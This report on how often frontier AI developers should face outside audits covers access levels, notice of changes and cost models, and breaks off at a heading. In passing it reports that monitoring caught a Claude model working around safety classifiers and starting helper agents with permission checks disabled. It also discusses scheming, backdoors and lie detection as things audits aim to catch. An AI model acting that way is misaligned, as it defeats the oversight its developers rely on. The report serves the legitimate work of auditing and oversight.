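# How Often Outsiders Should Audit Frontier AI Developers, and What Notice They Are Owed When Access Changes

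## Who examines frontier AI developers from outside, and what do they do?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and publish part of what they find, usually in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. They also let small research groups, government institutes and a few commercial firms test the models and read the companies' risk assessments. Since the autumn of 2026, some of these outsiders have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

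The case for outside examiners is much the same as in accounting or aviation. A company's own safety team works under the same release deadlines as everyone else there, and the public cannot check its conclusions because much of its evidence is confidential. Outside examiners are in a weak position too, because developers mostly take part voluntarily, although the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to outside evaluation. The two sides negotiate terms case by case in private contracts, so contracts differ in how often examiners return and what the company tells them when it changes a model or closes off a source of information.

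The terminology varies too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest attempt to standardise it. In the paper, verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit combines the two: an outside body with deep access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, which is a reason for some caution about their case for more auditing, but the definitions are useful regardless.

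### Four kinds of examination

The most common kind of outside examination is testing a model before release. The evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios through an API, a connection over which software sends prompts and receives answers. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others measure how it behaves. Each examination covers a single model, and time is short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risk, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release. It narrowed the scope of its assessment and then received four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The developer decides what goes into the system card, and some cards mention outside testers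 without naming them. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites when their contracts allow it.

Only some outside testing is a check on the developer. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three functions of the outside work its member companies commission. Outsiders may confirm the company's own tests by re-running them or reviewing the method. They may use their own methods to see whether the company's conclusions hold. Or they may supply expertise and staff that the company lacks, which makes them closer to contractors than to examiners. If a system card reports only that an outside group took part, readers cannot tell which of these the group did.

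In the second kind of work, the outsider reviews a risk report, which is a developer's own written assessment of the dangers its models pose, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, did this with Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Anthropic supplied evaluation results, information about deployment and descriptions of its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR also read an unredacted version of the relevant material, so it could tell the public whether the deletions were reasonable. The weakness of this kind of review is that it relies largely on evidence the developer selected.

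METR later wrote a risk report itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had withheld anything important to the report's conclusions.

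A compliance audit examines the company itself. The auditor compares what the company does with a stated standard, which may be a regulation, an industry norm or the company's own published safety policy. The auditor therefore needs decision records, internal documents and interviews with staff as well as access to the models. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in the full sense they describe did not yet exist, although some developers already hired conventional auditors to certify their information security. They want auditors to report the audit's scope, its conclusions and how much confidence those conclusions deserve. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version.

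Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company, not just its models, because a correct finding about one part can mislead. An auditor may establish that the flagship product has good controls but not examine an internal tool with much broader permissions. A company may guard its public API carefully but leave exposed the servers that hold its model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could copy and run without any safeguards. Safe components can also form an unsafe system, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of an agent that chains many small tasks together. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors", and testing one model before release cannot rule them out.

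The newest kind of outside examiner is the embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer for weeks or longer with some of the access that staff have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that in October 2026 six METR employees received company hardware, office space, access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and a right to publish that the company cannot veto. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations on narrower terms. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Developers choose their embedded evaluators, whereas regulators assign bank examiners. Working inside a developer also does not make an evaluator an auditor, because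 an audit needs a standard to check against. OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

### Why METR would not call its work an audit

METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023. Some people took this for an audit, so METR published a clarification: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations.

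Its reasons indicate what an audit needs. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to deploy. The team's access was also inadequate. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and never had the final version. That version could take in longer inputs and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the risk the testers were trying to measure.

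GPT-4's outside testers did honest work under the conditions they got, but they had not checked the released product and would not have spoken up about a serious problem. If their work had been called an audit, a customer or a legislator who heard that GPT-4 had passed would reasonably have assumed otherwise, and would have relied on an assurance that the testers never gave.

### The examiners and their money

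METR said in the same clarification that its priority was the science of evaluation, and it concentrates on what AI systems can do autonomously and how far they can speed up AI research. Apollo Research tests for "scheming", which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as a model "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". Transluce, a research nonprofit, specialises in evaluations that use a model's internal workings. SecureBio covers biology. The two government bodies that appear most often, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Commercial examiners include Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's AI business, which is working with Anthropic, and Goodfire, which analyses the internals of models. Goodfire is one of the four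 organisations in OpenAI's programme, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI.

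Philanthropists and the developers pay for most of the non-governmental work. Taxpayers fund the institutes. The British one reports £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart operates with substantially less. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

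METR declines fees, but it has disclosed other ties that could affect its independence. It needs non-public models and free computing from the companies, which gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of the people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict, because it already works with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies. NPR found no mention of this conflict in either company's press release about the evaluation work.

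Control over access gives developers the same kind of leverage over evaluators as paying them would. An evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may not get the next model, or may get it for fewer days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Brundage and colleagues suggest seeking money from other sources, such as insurers, a fund that a regulator administers, or a levy on the whole industry. They do not recommend one over another, because there is little evidence yet on how well any of them works. None of these would by itself guarantee access, which METR's example shows matters most.

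### How much confidence an audit can give

An auditor with three weeks and an API key cannot promise as much as one with three years and free access to the developer's building. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference explicit. Each level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not it is favorable to the developer. Each higher level keeps the access granted at the level below and adds more.

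| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions, with the option to switch off safety filters; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | About $300,000 to $600,000 |
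| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; governance records; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
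| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
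| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; several independent audit teams; short-notice and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The important divide is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but has to assume that the company is not lying. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor can also report that it reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for one deployment. The auditor looks for deliberate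 concealment in earnest only at AAL-3 and above. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They class METR's review of the Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, so a review of a risk report can count as an audit in their scheme. At the time of writing, they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

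They offer the cost figures "with very high uncertainty", and no market exists yet to check them against. The first two figures are per engagement and the last two are per year, which matters when comparing audit frequencies. Four AAL-1 audits in a year would cost roughly $1.2 million to $2.4 million at the estimated rates, which is in the range of an AAL-2 audit, and all four would have the same blind spot for concealment. Repeated audits catch what has changed since the last visit, but not what the auditor had no means of seeing on any visit.

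### How much access an evaluator gets

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which combines access to the model, information about it and time. These levels describe what the developer provides. They are easy to confuse with assurance levels, which have a similar abbreviation but describe the conclusion.

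At AL1 the evaluator has "black-box" access, which means sending prompts and reading the outputs. The evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought and test "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer provides basic information such as a list of safeguards and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before any user input. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 access may suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

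At AL2, or "grey-box" access, the evaluator can fine-tune the model, see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text, and read how the company ran its own tests. This level may suit a release with a significant jump in capability. At AL3, or "white-box" access, the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal states and read full internal reports. This level may suit the largest jumps in capability, or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation's result.

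The depth of access matters because some faults are hard to detect from outside. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find through prompts alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Deeper access also creates security risks, since an evaluator could leak what they see. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, on-site work and legal agreements.

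Time is the least settled part of the scheme. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators at AL1, the lowest level, have too little time to design their own tests, yet allot them at least 20 business days, the same minimum as at AL2. In practice, evaluators got far less. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The dimensions also interact, since an evaluator with five days can't make much use of a large set of internal documents.

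The two scales correspond only loosely. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores a model uses to choose the next piece of text, in AAL-1 audit access, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. Anyone comparing two evaluations by their labels should check what access the evaluators received.

### Two meanings of notice

"Notice" can mean two things in this field. Advance warning is what the developer learns before an inspection. Notice of change is what the evaluator or a monitoring committee learns when the developer changes what it reports or what it lets them see. A monitoring committee is a standing body that receives findings between audits and checks that promised reporting continues.

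Good practice may call for giving developers little notice of inspections but giving auditors plenty of notice when their access changes. A month's warning of an inspection gives a company a month to tidy up. That is a serious worry only if the auditor suspects concealment, which helps explain why Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for AAL-4. They do not claim that audits at the first two levels would catch a company that hides things, and at AAL-3 continuous monitoring serves much of the purpose of surprise inspections.

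An evaluator who misses a change to the system can reach wrong conclusions even when everyone is honest. Brundage and colleagues list cases that evaluators run into: a provider under heavy load substitutes a weaker or compressed version of the model without saying so, a new reasoning setting breaks an assumption the tests depended on, or an update arrives mid-evaluation and invalidates the results so far. The evaluator may then publish accurate measurements of a system that nobody uses any more. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to tell auditors about changes in advance.

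Evaluators also use "notice" to mean their own lead time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days of notice before a public release. This does not guarantee that the company will release the same model they test, or that anyone will tell them if it releases a different one.

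## How often is often enough?

An audit finding describes a developer at the time of the audit. Afterwards the developer trains another model, rewrites a system prompt or reorganises its safety team, and the finding becomes a less reliable guide. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". A sensible interval between audits therefore depends on how fast what is being audited changes, how likely each audit is to find a problem, and how much harm the problem does before it is found.

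### How quickly findings lose their value

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts findings by how long they stay current. An internal audit function is a team that examines a company for its board, separately from the managers whose work it checks. Its findings go out of date for the same reasons as an outside auditor's.

Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and companies keep changing their models. Findings about the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response, last longer because companies change these systems more slowly. Findings about governance, such as who may approve a release, last longest. Gomez and colleagues based this ranking on their own judgement and did not measure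 how quickly any finding goes out of date.

Unfortunately, the audits whose findings go out of date fastest are also the most expensive. Auditing a model takes scarce specialists and can delay a release, while auditing governance mostly takes interviews and documents. A company that wants to show regular audits at low cost will be drawn to governance, where findings stay current longest. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the danger with the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited them.

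### Thirteen launches in one year

Anthropic's launches give an idea of how much can happen between yearly audits. Suppose that an auditor had finished examining the company on 24 November 2025, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Over the following twelve months, Anthropic launched new models at least thirteen times:

- **To the end of June 2026:** Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, and Sonnet 5.
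- **From July 2026:** Opus 5, Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the most recent Fable and Mythos pair to 9 November, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* dates Haiku 5.5 to October. *Anthropic models*, an outside catalogue, lists the versions between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. The count treats each Fable and Mythos pair as one launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes that pair as the same model with different levels of safeguards.

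Thirteen launches in a year is one every four weeks. Gomez and colleagues, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the gap between major releases at about 110 days. The count above is higher partly because it includes smaller and cheaper models, which may not need as much scrutiny.

The count matters more because a new model does not always score as well on safety as the one before. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends, but was slightly easier to steer with a harmful system prompt. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily, although it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. An auditor could not have assumed that conclusions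 about Opus 5 also held for Mythos 5.1.

Safeguards change between models too. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's statement that the model's cybersecurity safeguards would block the same kinds of exchange as Fable 5's, except that Opus 5 would let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. An auditor who had tested Fable 5's safeguards would have needed to test that permission separately.

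A developer can change how a model behaves without launching a new one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm, and it largely fixed the problem by editing the system prompt on claude.ai. Another edit could undo that fix without an announcement. Software that uses the API also doesn't receive the claude.ai prompt, so an auditor who tested only the website would have learned little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

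### Matching the cadence to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose different cadences for different parts of a developer's work.

| What the auditor examines | When | What the auditor wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, release procedures, incident response, security | Once or twice a year, in depth | Does the company have sound rules, and do staff follow them? |
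| Training runs, further training of existing models, releases, incidents | When the event happens | Did the controls work this time, and was the decision reasonable? |
| Behaviour through the API, configuration, gradual drift, patterns of use | Continuously, by automated monitoring | Is the deployed system still within the limits the auditor approved? |

They add that how often audits happen should depend on the size of the risk, the uncertainty around it and the assurance level of the audit, as well as the speed of change. A lead auditor would combine the evidence from all three kinds of work.

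Combining yearly reviews, release reviews and automated monitoring makes sense because each misses things that the others can catch. Auditors who came once a year would not have seen most of Anthropic's thirteen launches as they happened. If auditors review only releases, a company may slowly stop following its own rules between them. Automated monitoring can detect a change in a model's answers within hours, but it cannot show whether managers overruled the safety team.

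Monitoring is particularly useful for rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content, and very rarely starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. An auditor who read 1,000 of those responses at random would have had less than a one in ten chance of seeing even one case. Targeted tests might do better. However, Anthropic was monitoring itself, and outsiders would need access to the same records to check its findings.

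The event trigger, which starts an audit outside the regular schedule, is the least developed part of the proposal. A new flagship model clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether an edit to a system prompt does, though Mythos 5 suggests that such edits can matter a good deal. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what counts as a material change, one large enough that an earlier finding may no longer hold. Until it does, developers will have an incentive to describe changes as minor.

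#### What the papers on compliance reviews and internal audit recommend

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends a slower schedule for checking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It sets out three packages, from minimalist to comprehensive. The minimalist package has no fixed schedule, and the other two call for a review every 12 months. The paper argues that even a company that cares more about compliance than cost may prefer yearly reviews, because the extra benefits of more frequent ones "may not outweigh the additional cost burden".

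Each way of scheduling reviews has weaknesses. A company with no fixed schedule can commission a review when it expects to look good. A fixed schedule can produce "review-time behavior", in which staff change their habits around the expected date and then revert. Reviews tied to releases take advantage of this tendency, since staff will be on their best behaviour when a mistake could do the most damage. But they may delay releases, which companies will resist, and they can become a burden for a company with many models.

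Yearly compliance reviews are compatible with the proposal of Brundage and colleagues, because a safety framework consists largely of rules and procedures, which change slowly. However, Miles Brundage, Aidan Homewood and several others worked on both papers, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often a company updates its audit plan from how often auditors examine each item on it. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, requires companies to reassess the risks behind the plan at least once a year and advises those in fast-moving fields to review them at least quarterly. An audit plan written in the summer of 2025 might have directed auditors to the wrong risks by November. In August, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people using its model were still closely directing operations. By November,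 it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

Gomez and colleagues treat yearly audits as the professional baseline for high-risk areas. They would reserve half-yearly or quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or for the period after a serious incident, and they note that few organisations document such frequent cycles, even in high-risk industries. They suggest rapid reviews for unexpected developments, which take six to eight weeks and offer only limited assurance. They regard continuous auditing as a useful addition, but it is expensive, requires specialist skills and careful handling of sensitive data, and uses automated tools that someone has to check.

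None of these papers tested one audit frequency against another. Their recommendations come from professional convention and from reasoning about costs and risks, so it helps to work through that reasoning with numbers.

### How long a problem stays hidden

The detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and its discovery by an outside auditor. Suppose audits happen at a regular interval T, and each independently has a chance p of finding a problem that exists at the time. Suppose also that problems are equally likely to start at any moment and last until an auditor finds them.

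On average, the first audit comes half an interval after the problem starts, which is a wait of T/2. The auditor may miss it. Something that succeeds with chance p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the auditor needs an average of 1/p − 1 further audits, each a full interval after the last. The mean delay is therefore:

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

A yearly audit that finds 90% of existing problems has a mean delay of 12 × (1/0.9 − 1/2), or 7.3 months. A quarterly audit that finds 30% has a mean delay of 3 × (1/0.3 − 1/2), or 8.5 months, so problems go undetected longer on average despite four times as many audits. To match the yearly audit, each quarterly audit would have to find about 34% of existing problems. The 90% and 30% figures are illustrative, because none of the papers discussed here gives a measured value of p for an AI audit.

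The averages don't show how the two schedules differ in the worst cases. After three months, 70% of problems remain hidden under the quarterly audits and 78% under the yearly audit. After a year, the figures are 24% and 10%. The deeper yearly audit is therefore the better choice for anyone worried mainly about problems that go unnoticed for years.

The formula also shows when to spend money on deeper audits and when to spend it on more frequent ones. Doubling the frequency halves the mean delay, and doubling the chance of detection always cuts it by more than half. In the quarterly example, moving from four audits a year to eight reduces the delay from 8.5 months to 4.25, while raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces it to 3.5. But even a perfect yearly audit takes six months on average to find a problem, so once p is high, only more frequent audits will shorten the delay by much.

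#### Where the assumptions fail

Some problems end before anyone finds them. A company may withdraw or update a faulty model before an audit, but after the fault has harmed users. Suppose a fault lasts two months. A yearly audit has a one in six chance of falling in that period, so an audit that detects 90% of existing problems will find the fault only 15% of the time. The quarterly audits, which are worse on average for lasting problems, will find it 20% of the time. Depth matters more than frequency for lasting faults in governance or security, but the reverse is true for short-lived faults in models. This supports the different cadences that Brundage and colleagues propose.

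Problems also cluster around events. If most problems start with a new release, an auditor who visits at each release will find them sooner than one who makes the same number of visits on fixed dates.

The most doubtful assumption is that each audit is an independent attempt. An auditor who repeats the same tests with the same access will probably miss the same things again. If the quarterly audits that find 30% of problems were independent, only 6% of problems would remain hidden after two years. If the auditor instead always caught three problems in ten and could never see the other seven, 70% would remain hidden however many audits followed. Smaller differences in how hard problems are to find also raise the average delay, because the hard problems add more delay than the easy ones save. The formula therefore gives something close to a best case.

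A company that can afford another audit may do better to hire a different auditor, or ask the same one to use different methods, than to repeat the last audit. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors partly for this reason.

### What makes an audit more likely to find something

If depth matters this much, it would help to know what makes detection more likely. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it received, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

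The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More queries and larger probes reduced the error substantially, while access to the models' inner workings made little difference. This is unsurprising, since the gap is a property of the outputs and an auditor can estimate it by collecting more of them.

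In the second task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer had answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes by how reliably they ranked a manipulated response above an honest one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries they received. Access to the raw score behind each prediction and to the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, raised the probes' average by roughly 0.19.

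The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers scored 0.90 on average. A probe given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, and one given 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer scored 0.98. Access to more layers barely improved the score.

These results help explain when repeated audits are worthwhile. More visits with the same access give an auditor more data, which helps with a question like the fairness gap, where the auditor lacks data. More visits don't help with the cheating task if the developer shows only final predictions, because the auditor would still be guessing. A developer that will not open its model to auditors can sometimes make up for this by allowing more queries, but only for some questions.

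The lie detectors also have a shared blind spot. Goyal and colleagues trained them on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, scores for two of the models were around 0.5. Training on more data often made this worse, probably because the probes fitted the lies they had already seen more closely. An auditor who used such a detector every month would still be checking only for the kinds of lies it could recognise.

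The experiments are limited because two of the three tasks used small models trained on artificial data, and the third used a benchmark, a standard set of test cases. The scores also cannot be used as values of p in the delay formula, because they measure how well a probe separates good cases from bad ones. Goyal and colleagues did not study how long an audit should last or how often to repeat it, though they suggest that others could add an audit's length to the same framework. They do show that a rule about audit frequency should specify the access each audit includes.

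### How the stakes change the interval

A shorter interval costs more but lets less harm accumulate. To see where the balance lies, suppose for simplicity that every audit finds every existing problem, so p = 1 and the mean delay is half an interval. Each audit costs C, new problems arise at a rate of r a year, and each problem does harm worth h a year until someone finds it. With T in years, the total yearly cost is:

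C/T + rhT/2

The first part is the cost of the audits and the second is the harm that accumulates before discovery. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at an interval of:

T = √(2C/(rh))

If each audit costs $1 million, two new problems arise each year, and each problem causes $16 million of harm a year, the cheapest interval between audits is three months. These figures are illustrative, and the table gives the yearly totals for other intervals.

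| Interval | Cost of audits | Harm before discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1 million | $16 million | $17 million |
| 6 months | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| 3 months | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| 1.5 months | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 1 month | $12 million | $1.3 million | $13.3 million |

If each problem did four times as much harm, the best interval would halve to six or seven weeks, because it shrinks with the square root of the harm. Nobody knows the true value of h, but misjudging it by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the total cost in this example by only 25%.

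A developer pays for audits, directly or through staff time, but other people suffer much of the harm when its models go wrong. If the developer expects to bear only a quarter of the harm, the best audit interval for the developer is twice as long as the best one overall, or six months instead of three in the example. This is a reason not to let developers alone decide how often they are audited, even if they calculate in good faith.

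#### Paying for depth

Real audits miss some problems. If an audit has a probability p of detecting a given problem, a lower p means a longer average delay before detection and proportionally more harm. The interval with the lowest total cost becomes √(C/(rh(1/p − 1/2))). If each type of audit is run at its own best interval, the type with the lowest C(1/p − 1/2) has the lowest total cost.

Suppose that a light audit costs $450,000 and finds 30% of problems, while a deep one costs $1 million and finds 90%. The prices are in line with Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2, but the detection rates are again invented. On this measure, the light audit comes to about $1.3 million and the deep one to about $0.6 million, so the deep audit is the better purchase even at more than twice the price. It would remain so as long as it found at least 56% of problems. The light audit's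 minimum cost is also higher than the deep one's, and reaching it would require an audit every 26 days, which is less time than many light audits take.

As the stakes rise, the ideal interval between audits eventually becomes shorter than the time an audit takes. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. At that point, a developer needs continuous monitoring or embedded evaluators instead of more frequent audits.

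#### When harm cannot be undone

The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when an auditor finds the cause. This is reasonable for a faulty safeguard that lets through a few harmful answers each day, but not for stolen model weights, because a company that discovers the theft a week later cannot get them back.

One can include such losses by multiplying their size by their probability. A 1.6% yearly chance of losing $1 billion gives an expected loss of $16 million a year, the same as in the example. This method may be adequate for a large financial loss, but few would accept it for a catastrophe that killed many people, where both the probability and the value of what is at stake are open to dispute.

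When audits happen matters as well as how often. If the worst harm is likely to come in the first days after a release, shortening the interval between audits from three months to six weeks will do little to prevent it, but an audit before the release could. For irreversible harms, audits should therefore be triggered before the decision that creates the risk, such as a release or the start of a large training run. Regular audits then serve mainly to check that the company keeps its safeguards in place.

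### The case for less frequent audits

The calculations so far put a price on each audit but are based on qualified people being available to do it. The specialised nonprofits and institutes have only a few hundred. If one team spent 20 business days evaluating each of Anthropic's thirteen launches, in line with AEF-1, the work would fill all 52 weeks of the year. If each launch instead started a rapid review of six to eight weeks, between one and two reviews would be under way at any time, on average, at Anthropic alone.

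Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine high-risk industries and estimated that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. They call this a rough initial estimate. They propose that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, and that private firms, under public supervision, handle most governance audits, security audits and tests through the API.

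Dividing the work this way would ease the shortage, because yearly governance reviews and reviews of new models need different people. Homewood and colleagues note that the large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but little knowledge of frontier AI, while groups such as METR and Apollo have the reverse. Accountants could do much of the yearly review with advice from specialists, who would then have more time for new models. The shortage is therefore a stronger argument against quarterly full audits than against yearly ones.

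Audits also take up staff time, because employees have to give interviews, find documents, demonstrate procedures and follow up on recommendations. Gomez and colleagues point out that much of this work falls on safety and engineering teams, who have to put other work aside for it. Past a certain point, more auditing could make a company less safe. Automating the collection of evidence would reduce the burden, but someone has to build and maintain the software, and a company in the middle of an incident has little time for that or for auditors.

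The security risk of outside access is also a reason not to audit often. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many third parties had access, or how many of them were auditors. The risk probably depends more on how many people have access and how much they can see than on how often they visit, so a returning team under the same controls adds less risk than a new one. Companies can log what auditors read, keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room and vet auditors as they would vet new staff. Auditors may also find security weaknesses for the company to fix.

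Frequent audits can also become routine. Homewood and colleagues warn that overly frequent reviews may lose quality, and that vague safety commitments encourage box-ticking because almost any behaviour can satisfy them. In the earlier example, quarterly audits beat a thorough yearly one only if each finds at least 34% of existing problems. If the pressure to finish four audits a year reduces them to checking that documents exist, the detection rate could easily fall below 34%. The company would then take longer to learn of its problems while appearing to receive more scrutiny.

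Reviews after releases need not repeat the whole audit. If an auditor has examined a company's release procedure in depth within the past year, a review of a new model can concentrate on whether staff followed the procedure and what is different about the model. A small model with familiar safeguards might need a few days, while one with new capabilities or looser safeguards might need the full 20 business days or more. The auditor has to be able to decide how long the review takes, because a developer with a launch date to meet has an incentive to prefer a short one.

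## What have other industries learned about frequent and surprise inspections?

The delay calculations above assume that a problem persists until an auditor finds it. That is reasonable for an honest mistake, but managers who are cutting corners can stop while the auditor is there and resume afterwards. Regulators of factories, food markets and nuclear plants have dealt with this for decades, and economists have measured how much surprise inspections and more frequent inspections each help.

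### Why a known date weakens deterrence

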